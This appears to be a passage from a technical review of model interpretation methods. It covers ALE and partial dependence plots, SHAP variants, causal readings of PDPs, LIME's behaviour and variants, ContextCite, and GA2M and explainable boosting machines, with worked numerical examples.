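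Two-feature ALE plots can also mislead, because they leave out the main effects. In the census model, the interaction surface for a 75-year-old fell by 0.5 (in log-odds of a high income) between 35 and 80 working hours a week. With the main effect of hours added back, the effect was a rise of about 0.6.

The number of intervals is also hard to choose. Heiß and colleagues show that dividing the feature into intervals biases the curve, and that the bias disappears as the intervals narrow. But narrower intervals contain fewer rows, so their averages are noisier. In the simulations by Heiß and colleagues, ALE was particularly sensitive to sample size. Wide intervals also bring back some of the extrapolation. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.99, a case with x2 = 0 almost always has an x1 within 0.3 of zero, so moving x1 to 1 takes the case well outside the data.

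Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), who propose a rival method in *NObSP*, add that numerical errors accumulate along the ALE curve, that ALE is sensitive where a model's slope changes abruptly, and that the curve does not extend naturally beyond the observed range.

Friedman's result for products, described earlier, holds for PDPs however correlated the features are, but for ALE it is guaranteed only when the two parts of the product are independent. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the statistician Ulrike Grömping argued in 2020 that PDPs are conceptually sounder than both alternatives. The paper also warns that people can build models to produce misleading PDPs.

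### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have debated the same choice of average mainly for SHAP, a method that divides one prediction among the features using Shapley values from game theory. SHAP needs the average prediction when only some of the features are known. The "interventional" version fixes the known features and averages over the others as if they were unrelated to the known ones, as a PDP does. The "conditional" version averages only over cases that share the known values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum as advocates of the interventional version and Aas, Jullum and Løland as advocates of the conditional version.

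The best argument for the interventional side is that a feature the model never uses should have no effect. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives an example with health-survey data from 25,535 people. A linear model predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not from body-mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body-mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features the model uses.

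This matters to people who want to change a prediction. In the same paper, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by each version of SHAP, then set the top ten in each ranking to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, since changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change the prediction.

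Advocates of the conditional approach object that a model's output for impossible cases is not worth explaining. Aas and colleagues argue that including this output can give highly correlated features implausibly large effects. Sharing credit among correlated features can also be useful. For example, a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response does not care which of several equally good models training happened to produce.

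*True to the Model or True to the Data?* tests this with real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP. The researchers also tried an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, and found that its weights already spread the credit among correlated genes. A biologist could therefore keep interventional SHAP and use an elastic net instead of a lasso.

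The paper concludes that the choice depends on the application. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) accepts that the two versions suit different settings, and prefers the interventional version for its court example and the conditional version for its hospital example. But it rejects the slogan, arguing that conditional values are true to both the model and the data.

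The argument from unused features is hard to rebut when the goal is to show how a trained model uses its features. A plot that shows an effect of body-mass index on a model that does not use it mainly describes the population. Such a plot can still be useful, for instance to check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, that its developers removed.

The objection about impossible cases remains, and ALE is meant to answer it without attributing effects to features the model doesn't use. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, extend ALE from curves to importance scores. They argue that conditional scores can also make an important feature look unimportant because a correlated feature could replace it. ALE would not satisfy the biologist, though, because the curve for a gene is flat if the lasso drops that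 gene.

### When a partial dependence plot shows a cause

So far the curves have described only the model. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula for a PDP is the same as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating a causal effect from observational data. If the model accurately predicts the average outcome, its PDP shows what would happen on average if someone intervened to set the feature to each value, provided that the other features meet two conditions:

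- None of them is an effect of the plotted feature, direct or indirect.
- Together they account for every common cause of the plotted feature and the outcome. In Pearl's terms, they block every "back-door path" between the two.

The analyst cannot confirm these conditions from the data, and so has to know something about how the features cause one another. *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models"* (Zhao, 2024) adds that the data must contain a realistic mix of cases at every value of the feature. Without that mix, the plot again relies on extrapolation.

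Zhao and Hastie use the Boston housing data to show one case where a causal reading is plausible and another where it fails. The plausible case is air pollution, which is probably an effect of the other features, such as industry and distance from the city, and not a cause of them. In the PDPs of three models, predicted prices hardly change with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until it passes a threshold, then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether an unmeasured common cause explains the drop.

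Distance from the main employment centres fails the first condition because it can influence other features in the model, such as the crime rate. In the raw data, homes farther out cost more, but the PDP slopes the other way, with the highest prices very close to the centres. The PDP varies distance while holding crime and the other features fixed, so it leaves out any benefit of distance that comes through lower crime. It may fairly show the direct effect of distance, but it has the wrong sign for the total effect.

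Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, construct an example with exact equations. Parental income P raises school funding F, and both influence a graduate's starting salary S. Apart from noise,

F = 2·P³ and S = F − P²

A model that learned the second equation perfectly would have a PDP for P of −P² plus a constant, which falls by 2.25 between P = 0 and P = 1.5. If someone raised parental income from 0 to 1.5, funding would rise too, and the average salary would go up by 4.5. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from these equations. Its PDP for parental income went up, so it showed the wrong direction even for the direct effect.

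One remedy is to draw the curve using a causal model of the features. When feature P changes, the causal model updates feature F, which depends on P, before the predictor runs. The plot then shows P's total effect on the prediction, but its accuracy depends on that of the assumed causal model.

Neither ALE nor a better predictor removes the need for such assumptions. Zhu and Apley recall that citrus fruit prevented scurvy in sailors but boiled citrus juice did not, because boiling degrades vitamin C. A model with citrus consumption as its only feature could predict scurvy well and still lead someone to try boiled juice as a remedy.

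Zhao goes further and argues that even explaining the model alone requires a causal account of its inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model is f = x2. If x1 does not cause x2, changing x1 has no effect on the prediction. But if x2 is produced by multiplying x1 by a third random sign, flipping x1 also flips x2 and therefore the prediction. The data and the model are identical in the two situations, so a PDP, an ALE curve and a conditional average would all be flat for x1 in both.

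## LIME and the effect of features on one prediction

LIME explains a single prediction, while partial dependence and ALE curves describe a model over a population. A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know about one prediction, and the slope of an average curve can have the wrong sign for that applicant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME because a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply enough near any one case for a linear model to imitate it there. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025.

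### From samples to coefficients

LIME searches for a simple model g, the surrogate, that imitates the complex model f near the case x. The explanation is the g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

Here πx gives each sample a weight that falls with its distance from x. L measures how far the predictions of g are from those of f under these weights. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which keeps g short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models for g and allow at most K features, so Ω is zero up to that limit and infinite beyond it. For L they use a weighted sum of squared differences:

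L = sum over samples z of exp(−d²/σ²) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where d is the distance between z and x, and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes the weights fall quickly, so only samples close to x count.

To explain why a classifier assigned a document to some class, LIME takes four steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the document and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class.
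3. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original.
4. Select K words with a lasso, then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

The coefficient of a word estimates how much its presence adds to the probability. The classifier may work on long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but the inputs of g are ones and zeros that mark each word as present or absent. For images, LIME divides the picture into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and greys out a random selection in each copy. For tables, it draws new values for the features.

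Ribeiro and colleagues used the text version of LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be seen from its accuracy.

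Each LIME explanation covers one case, and users can't read an explanation for every case. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, which picks a few cases to show. It scores each feature by the square root of its summed absolute coefficients over all cases. It then repeatedly adds the case whose explanation has the highest total score, counting only features that the chosen cases do not yet cover. This greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

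Ribeiro et al. also acknowledged that g is limited in what it can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the prediction, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

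The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook one husky on snow for a wolf and one wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that counted towards each prediction, and answered the questions again.

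Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue. (Three independent evaluators judged the answers by majority.)

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look. The classifier also had a single major flaw, of a kind that highlighted patches show well. The result shows that LIME can expose such a flaw to people with some training, but not how well it works for subtler flaws.

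### LIME on the running example

The running example shows exactly what the coefficients measure. Take f(x) = x1 + x2² + 2·x1·x3 and the case (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the prediction is 1.25. The true slopes there are 2 for x1, 1 for x2 and 1 for x3. Suppose LIME draws many samples from the standard normal population, weights them by exp(−d²/σ²) and fits a linear model to the three features. The coefficients are then

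(1 + λ, λ, λ), where λ = 2/(2 + σ²)

The derivation is short:

1. For a feature with value a in the explained case, multiplying the standard normal curve by the weights gives another normal curve, with mean λ·a and variance 1 − λ. The weighted samples therefore centre on the point (λ/2, λ/2, λ/2), which lies between the case and the mean of the data.
2. Let u1, u2 and u3 be the distances from this centre along each feature. Written in terms of them, f is a constant, plus a linear part whose coefficients are the slopes of f at the centre, plus u2² + 2·u1·u3. These last two terms are uncorrelated with u1, u2 and u3, so they do not affect the fitted coefficients.
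3. The coefficients are therefore the slopes of f at the centre, which are 1 + λ for x1 and λ for x2 and x3.

So LIME finds the exact slopes of f, but at a different point from the case it is meant to explain. The coefficients approach the slopes at that case, (2, 1, 1), as the kernel narrows and λ approaches 1. As the kernel widens, λ approaches 0 and the coefficients approach (1, 0, 0), the slopes at the mean of the data, so x2 and x3 seem to have no effect.

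At the case (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5), the same steps give the coefficients (1 − λ, λ, −λ). The coefficient of x3 has changed sign because raising x3 lowers the prediction when x1 is negative. A partial dependence plot cannot show this, since it has a single curve for x3 across all cases, and that curve is flat. However, the coefficient of x1 is now too large at any kernel width, because the true slope of x1 at this case is zero and 1 − λ reaches zero only in the limit of an infinitely narrow kernel.

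### The library's defaults

Most people run LIME through its Python library and keep the default settings. For tabular data, its documentation lists defaults of 5,000 samples and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. The samples are centred on the mean of the data, not on the case being explained. By default, LIME fits a ridge regression, which is a linear regression that shrinks the coefficients slightly.

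The source file *lime tabular* takes the square root of the weight, so σ² in the formula above is twice the square of the library's width. With three features, σ² is 3.375 and λ is 0.37. If the user turns off binning, which the next paragraphs describe, the coefficients for the case (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) are about (1.37, 0.37, 0.37), which are closer to the slopes at the mean of the data than to those at the case itself.

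The default width grows with the number of features, even if the model ignores the extra ones. If the table had 17 more columns that f never uses, λ would fall to 0.08 and the coefficients to (1.08, 0.08, 0.08), although the model and its prediction would be the same. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that the default is too wide to count as local. An optional setting centres the samples on the explained case, which in this example gives the exact slopes (2, 1, 1) at every width. For functions with sharper bends, it would give an average slope around the case.

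By default, the library also sorts each continuous feature into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. For a standard normal feature, the bin edges are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The user then gets a coefficient for the statement "x2 is between 0 and 0.67" instead of one for x2. To make a sample, the library picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value inside it. Each input of g is 1 if the sample and the case are in the same bin for that feature and 0 otherwise, and the distance between the sample and the case depends only on how many features are in different bins.

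Each coefficient is then the weighted average prediction for samples where the feature is in the case's bin, minus the weighted average for samples where it is in another bin. For the case (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the coefficients are about (0.46, −1.29, 0.02).

The slope of x2 is 1, but its coefficient is now negative. Both are correct. A small increase in x2 raises the prediction, but values between 0 and 0.67 have small squares, so predictions in that bin are lower than elsewhere. The coefficient of x3 is close to zero because the weights are only slightly larger for samples with positive x1, so the effects of x3 at positive and negative x1 nearly cancel. Yet replacing x3 = 0.5 with its average value of 0 would lower this prediction by 0.5.

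At (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) the coefficient of x3 is again 0.02, so binning also removes the sign reversal. This happens because a bin coefficient measures the effect of having this value instead of others, and the product 2·x1·x3 equals 0.5 at both points.

### What the theory shows

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived a formula for LIME's coefficients with binned features and a linear f. They simplified the default method in several ways. They left out the ridge penalty, took the samples and bin edges from a normal distribution with the same variance for every feature, and based the weights on the actual distance from the case instead of the number of features in different bins. If f has slope aj in feature j, the coefficient approaches

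βj = −aj·θj / (αj·(1 − αj))

as the number of samples grows. Here αj is the share of the weighted samples in the case's bin. The weighted values of the feature follow a bell curve, and θj is the variance of that curve times the difference between its heights at the upper and lower edges of the bin. A little algebra turns this into a form that is easier to read:

βj = aj · (mean of feature j inside the bin − mean outside it)

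The coefficient is proportional to the slope, so a feature that f ignores gets a coefficient of zero. The constant of proportionality depends on the bin and the kernel width, so features with equal slopes can get very different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate this with f = 10·x1 − 10·x2 and eight unused features. In one case, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2. They conclude that users should not over-interpret the sizes of the coefficients.

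The second factor can also be zero. This happens when the weighted samples centre on the middle of the bin, because the feature then has the same mean inside and outside the bin. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width in their example from 1 to 0.53, x2 disappeared from the explanation while x1 stayed. For the model f = x1, explained at x1 = 0.5, the formula gives a coefficient of zero at σ = 0.98, so the explanation would omit the only feature the model depends on.

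In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analyse LIME with its default weights and include nonlinear models. Features that the model f doesn't use still get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and a small change to f changes the explanation only slightly. For models that divide the data into boxes, such as decision trees, they find artefacts in the explanations that can mislead.

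They also prove that the explanation depends only on which bins the case falls into. In the running example, the cases (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) therefore get the same explanation, although the slopes are (1.2, 0.2, 0.2) at the first and (2.2, 1.2, 1.2) at the second. But moving x2 from 0.67 to 0.68 puts it in the top bin, where squares are large, and its coefficient jumps from −1.29 to 1.29.

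Text and images have no such bins, because words and superpixels are either present or absent. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives LIME's coefficients in the limit of many samples and shows that they are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, the coefficient of a superpixel resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. A pixel's integrated gradient is its change from a reference image multiplied by the average slope along the path between the two images, so this coefficient too differs from the slope at the image itself.

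### Variation between runs

Because LIME draws random samples, two runs on the same case give different coefficients. In the running example with 5,000 samples, the default width and no binning, the coefficient of x3 varies around 0.37 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. With 100 samples, the standard deviation would be about 0.22, and the coefficient would occasionally have the wrong sign.

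*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) reports that LIME gave nonzero scores to two features whose coefficients were zero throughout the test model. Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem implies that an unused feature's score is zero apart from sampling noise, so these scores should shrink with more samples.

The simplest way to make LIME's explanations vary less between runs is to draw more samples, but this requires more calls to the model. Some variants change the sampling instead. Ordinary LIME draws samples from the whole population and then gives little weight to most of the distant ones, which wastes them. GLIME builds the weights into the sampling, so it draws more samples near the case and counts them equally. DLIME replaces random samples with training rows selected by clustering, so repeated runs agree exactly.

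Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, propose a larger change to LIME for classifiers. They start from random points near the case, shift each one just far enough to change the predicted class, and then shift the result back until the original class returns. The two end points lie close together on opposite sides of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class switches. A logistic regression fitted to many such pairs approximates the part of the boundary nearest to the case.

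Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with LIME and three of its variants, including GLIME, on six datasets and three types of neural network. ABLE was the most stable method in 12 of the 18 combinations, with four ties, and reproduced the model's classifications best in 16. They tried four versions of ABLE on each combination, which gave it more chances to win. LIME estimates the model's slopes at the case, while ABLE describes the nearest decision boundary. If the model rejects an applicant with near certainty, the slopes may be almost zero, but the boundary still shows which changes would lead to approval.

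### Dependence on the kernel width

Drawing more samples does not remove the effect of the kernel width. In the running example, the width determines the point at which LIME estimates the slopes. The table gives the coefficients for the case (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) without binning. The fit is the share of the weighted variance in f that the surrogate reproduces. The last column shows how many equally weighted samples would carry as much information as 5,000 weighted ones.

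| Width σ | Coefficients | Fit | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.00, 1.00, 1.00) | 99% | 3 |
| 0.5 | (1.89, 0.89, 0.89) | 89% | 350 |
| 1.84 (default) | (1.37, 0.37, 0.37) | 36% | 3,700 |
| 5 | (1.07, 0.07, 0.07) | 17% | 4,900 |

Narrower kernels bring the coefficients closer to the true slopes and improve the fit, but they leave fewer samples with significant weight. At a width of 0.1, the 5,000 samples have an effective sample size of about three, fewer than the four numbers (three coefficients and a constant) that the linear model has to estimate. The coefficients in that row are what LIME would find with unlimited samples, and a real run could give very different ones.

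The kernel width can also change the sign of a coefficient. For a case with x3 = −1, the coefficient of x1 is 1 − 2λ. The true slope is −1, and a narrow kernel gives a coefficient close to that. At σ = 1.41 the coefficient is zero, and at the default width it is about 0.26. A user who kept the default would conclude that raising x1 raises the prediction, when a small increase lowers it.

Amoukou and Brunel tested this on the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the rows and ran LIME on the rest with two kernel widths: the median distance between pairs of rows, which is a common rule of thumb, and half that distance. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. Coefficients near zero change sign easily, so the share may be lower among important features. But nobody knows the true slopes of a real model,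 so the user can't tell which width gives the better explanation.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists OptiLIME as one of the variants of LIME. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances a close fit against stable coefficients. The search requires a lot of computation, and it replaces an arbitrary width with an arbitrary balance between the two aims, although the user can at least state that balance.

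Amoukou and Brunel's remedy, R-LOCO, measures how much worse the prediction for each row becomes without each feature, then groups rows with similar results. It doesn't use a kernel. A new case receives the average scores of the group it falls into. On a California dataset, R-LOCO took 33.5 seconds to set up and 0.03 seconds to produce its explanations, while LIME took 34.7 seconds to produce its own. On a smaller diabetes dataset, R-LOCO took 1.6 seconds in total and LIME took 0.8. R-LOCO's scores show how much a feature matters to the accuracy of predictions in a region, but not whether raising the feature raises the prediction, which an applicant would need to know when deciding what to change.

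### Poor local fit

Even with a sensible width and plenty of samples, a linear surrogate may approximate f poorly. In the running example at the default width, it accounts for 36% of the weighted variance. At the explained case, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it predicts 1.58, while f predicts 1.25. Garreau and von Luxburg show that with binned features, the surrogate's error at the explained case generally does not shrink to zero, even when f is linear. The library reports the surrogate's fit and its prediction for the case along with the coefficients, so a user can check both before relying on an explanation.

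Knab and colleagues distinguish two causes of a poor fit. The samples may not represent the neighbourhood of the case, or the surrogate may be too simple for the shape of f there. Shrestha and colleagues address both with a variant called HF-LIME. It samples from a ball around the case, more densely near the centre, so it doesn't need to weight the samples afterwards. It then fits a sum of hinge functions instead of a straight line. A hinge function is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other, so a sum of them can bend, and products of hinges can represent interactions.

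The tests of HF-LIME covered five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. They used root mean squared error to measure the typical gap between the surrogate's probabilities and the classifier's. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier variant that samples from a ball but fits a straight line, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better sampling, and a smaller part from the bends in HF-LIME's surrogate.

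The test somewhat favours both variants, because Shrestha and colleagues measured the error on points drawn from the same kind of ball that the variants use. But this doesn't fully explain some of LIME's larger errors. For a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probability model) on data about wines, LIME's error at the default width was 0.65, compared with 0.25 for HF-LIME. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

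HF-LIME also fits well over a wider range of kernel widths than LIME does. For a random forest on the wine data, its error rose from 0.005 at the narrowest width to 0.065 at the widest, while LIME's rose from 0.04 to 0.55. Shrestha and colleagues measured only the fit, not whether each feature's effect keeps the same sign when the width changes.

A closer fit makes the explanation longer. A linear surrogate gives one number per feature, whereas a hinge model can give several, each valid on one side of a threshold. A surrogate flexible enough to fit any neighbourhood would itself need explaining. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use another flexible surrogate, a decision tree that they convert into a small neural network and then adjust to match the complex model. They report that it fits better than LIME's usual surrogates but takes more computation.

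A good fit to the samples is also of little use if the samples are unrealistic. LIME's default sampling draws each feature separately and ignores correlations, so it creates the same kinds of impossible cases as a partial dependence plot. Some variants try to avoid this. Khadka and colleagues describe one, CALIME, which generates samples that follow the causal relationships between features but has to infer those relationships from a reference dataset.

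These faults are unintentional, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that a dishonest developer can also manipulate such explanations while barely changing the predictions.

### Tracing a language model's answer to its input

LIME's procedure for text also works on language models, which produce text instead of a class. When a chatbot answers a question about a long document, the user may want to know which sentences the answer relied on. ContextCite, which researchers at MIT published in 2024, deletes random sets of sentences from the document and computes how probable the original answer is after each deletion. It then fits a sparse linear model to the log-odds of those probabilities. A sentence with a large positive coefficient made the answer more likely.

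A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After each deletion, we can therefore compute the probability of the original answer by running the model on the shortened document followed by that answer, without having the chatbot write a new one.

A simpler method would delete one sentence at a time, but it fails when a document contains repeated information. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the answer has probability 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so both would get a score of zero. If each sentence is instead deleted at random with probability one half, the answer always has probability 1 when the first sentence is present. When the first sentence is absent, the average probability is 0.5, because the second sentence remains half the time. A linear model fitted to these probabilities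 therefore gives each sentence a coefficient of 0.5.

If the answer instead needs both sentences, because each contains half of the fact, the average probability is 0.5 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is absent. Each sentence again gets a coefficient of 0.5, even though the chatbot needs only one of the sentences when the fact is repeated and both when it is divided. To distinguish the two cases, the linear model needs another term that equals 1 when both sentences are present and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient would be −1 for the repeated fact and 1 for the divided one.

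## GA2M and additive models with pairs of features

An extra term for two inputs that act together can repair an additive model as well as a LIME surrogate. Lou and colleagues built a whole class of models, the GA2M, around such terms. A GA2M makes the predictions itself, so its explanation cannot differ from the model. Its formula is

g(y) = β0 + Σ si(xi) + Σ sij(xi, xj)

where y is the prediction, g is the link function, β0 is a constant, si is the curve for feature i, and sij is a surface for features i and j. The second sum covers only the pairs that the fitting procedure selects.

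A one-feature curve can be drawn on an ordinary graph, and a two-feature surface can be drawn as a heat map, with a feature along each side and colour showing the height. Together these plots contain the whole model. A reader could look up a case's value on each plot, add the numbers, and get the exact prediction (after undoing the link function, if there is one).

The running example is f(x) = x1 + x2² + 2·x1·x3 with independent features. A perfectly fitted GA2M has the same terms as the functional decomposition, which are the constant 1, x1, x2² − 1 and the surface 2·x1·x3. A plain additive model misses the surface, which is a saddle, high where x1 and x3 have the same sign and low where their signs differ.

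### Curves first, pairs second

A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 possible pairs. Lou and colleagues first describe a thorough way to choose among them. It fits the best additive model, tries a surface for every pair on the remaining errors, keeps the pair that helps most, refits the whole model, and repeats until the accuracy stops improving. This takes too long on large datasets, so they divide the work into two stages:

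1. Fit the single-feature curves alone, as accurately as possible.
2. Freeze the curves and compute the residuals, meaning the outcomes minus the predictions. Rank all pairs by how well they explain the residuals, and fit surfaces to the residuals for the top K pairs.

The analyst chooses K.

Lou and colleagues fitted the curves by gradient boosting with small, bagged trees. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), the first large comparison of ways to fit additive models, had found this method best on datasets with few or moderately many features. Boosting adds up many small corrections, each a tree fitted to the residuals of the trees before it. Bagging trains copies of a tree on random samples of the rows and averages their predictions.

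Ordinary decision trees do not suit the surfaces because they choose their first split by how much it reduces the error on its own, and after the first stage no single split reduces it. In the running example, the residual is 2·x1·x3, which averages zero on both sides of any cut on x1. The error falls only when a cut on x1 is combined with cuts on x3. Lou and colleagues therefore choose three cuts together, one on the first feature and a separate one on the second feature on each side of that cut. They also try this with the two features swapped and keep the better result.

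### Ranking the pairs with FAST

Fitting a surface to each of thousands of pairs just to rank them would be slow, so Lou and colleagues' search method, FAST, uses a much cruder model of each pair. It cuts each feature once, which divides the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the mean residual in each quadrant. It tries the possible combinations of cuts and scores the pair by the lowest squared error.

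In the running example, the best cuts for x1 and x3 are at zero. The average absolute value of a standard normal feature is √(2/π), so the mean of 2·x1·x3 is 4/π, or about 1.27, in the quadrants where the signs agree, and −4/π where they differ. These means account for (4/π)² ≈ 1.62 of the residual variance of 4, or about 41%. For the pairs (x1, x2) and (x2, x3), the mean is zero in every quadrant because the omitted feature averages zero there, so neither pair removes any of the variance. FAST therefore ranks the true pair first, even though four constants approximate its saddle-shaped surface poorly.

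The method is quick because it reads the data only once per pair:

1. Sort each feature into b bins with equal numbers of rows. This gives b² cells for the pair.
2. Go through the rows once, recording how many fall in each cell and the sum of their residuals.
3. Build cumulative tables that hold these totals for all cells below a given cut on each feature.
4. For each combination of cuts, read the totals for one quadrant from the tables. Get the other three by subtracting from the totals for each feature alone.
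5. Add up S²/n over the four quadrants, where S is a quadrant's sum of residuals and n is its number of rows.

The squared error equals the sum of all squared residuals minus the result of step 5. That sum is the same for every pair, so the pair with the highest result has the lowest error. With N rows and b bins per feature, the work for one pair grows with N + b². Lou and colleagues used eight bins in their main tests, which gives 49 combinations of cuts. Eight was about the best number in trials on random functions. With fewer bins, FAST could miss some kinds of interaction, and with more, it could mistake noise for an interaction.

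FAST cannot detect every interaction from four quadrant means. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, simulated data in which one interaction was proportional to sin(πx5)·sin(πx6). Each quadrant contains both peaks and troughs of this term, which nearly cancel in the mean. For independent standard normal features, the best cuts remove only about 3% of the term's variance, compared with 41% for a plain product of the two features. When Hu and colleagues gave the features a correlation of 0.5, FAST missed this interaction and another sine-shaped one. Their own search method, which fits a small tree with flexible curves in its leaves to each pair, found both.

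### The 2013 experiments

Lou and colleagues tested GA2M on ten datasets with between 4,601 and 1.2 million rows. Five had numerical outcomes and five had two classes. For each dataset, they divided the error of every model by the error of a plain additive model, then averaged these ratios:

| Model | Numerical outcomes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.52 | 1.79 |
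| Additive model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GA2M with FAST | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.79 |

On average, adding pairs of features closed most of the gap between additive models and random forests, but the benefit varied a lot between datasets. The error rate fell from 17.8% to 8.6% on a letter-recognition task, but fell only from 28.8% to 28.2% on a physics task.

These results are better evidence for accuracy than for readability, because the models could contain up to 1,000 pairs, which is more heat maps than anyone would read. The results also don't always show that FAST chose well. For a telecommunications dataset with 49 columns, 1,000 is most of the possible pairs, and pairs picked at random did almost as well as those from FAST. The typical error was 10.6 with FAST, 11.4 with random pairs and 21.6 without pairs.

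In a separate experiment, Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 cases simulated from a formula with ten features and eleven interacting pairs. FAST ranked ten of the true pairs at the top but placed the eleventh, a weak one, below a pair that does not interact. Two slower methods ranked all eleven at the top. One of them, Grove, compares models that are allowed to use an interaction with models that are not, and it took almost a week. FAST ranked the pairs in less than a second once the additive model was ready. The H statistic, which uses partial dependence, was much less accurate than the other three methods.

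FAST ranks pairs poorly when there are many candidates and few rows. In simulations with 100 features, it needed at least a million rows to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 means every true pair ranks above every false one.

Correlated features can also produce false pairs. Lou and colleagues repeated the test after making x6, which the formula does not use, nearly a copy of x1. FAST then reported an interaction between x2 and x6, because x2 interacts with x1. When boosting fitted surfaces to the top 20 pairs, the weight of the x2-x6 surface fell quickly, so it would rank low in a list of the finished terms by size.

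Lou and colleagues measure a term's size by its standard deviation over the data. In the running example, this is 1 for x1, 1.41 for x2, 0 for x3 and 2 for the pair, so the pair's heat map is the first plot to look at.

### The explainable boosting machine

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the widely used implementation of GA2M. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, introduced it as part of a Microsoft library for Python. To fit the curves, it takes small steps and visits the features in turn:

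1. Sort each feature into bins, and start with a constant prediction and flat curves.
2. Compute the residuals.
3. Fit a very small tree to the residuals, using only the first feature.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a small number, the learning rate, and add it to that feature's curve.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next feature, returning to the first after the last. Stop when predictions for held-out rows no longer improve.

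The software then selects pairs with FAST and fits their surfaces in the same round-robin way. Each tree in the first stage uses only one feature, so all the trees for age add up to a single curve. A tree's output is constant between its splits, so the curve is a series of steps, and the software stores it as a table with one number for each bin. Training takes longer than for similar tree methods, but a prediction only requires looking up a few numbers and adding them.

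The low learning rate matters when features overlap. Suppose that two columns are identical, that the outcome equals their common value, and that each tree could fit the residual exactly. With a learning rate of 1, the first column would get the whole effect. With a rate of 0.04, the first column gets 4% of the residual, the second gets 4% of what remains, and so on. The first column ends up with 51% of the effect and the second with 49%, so their order hardly matters.

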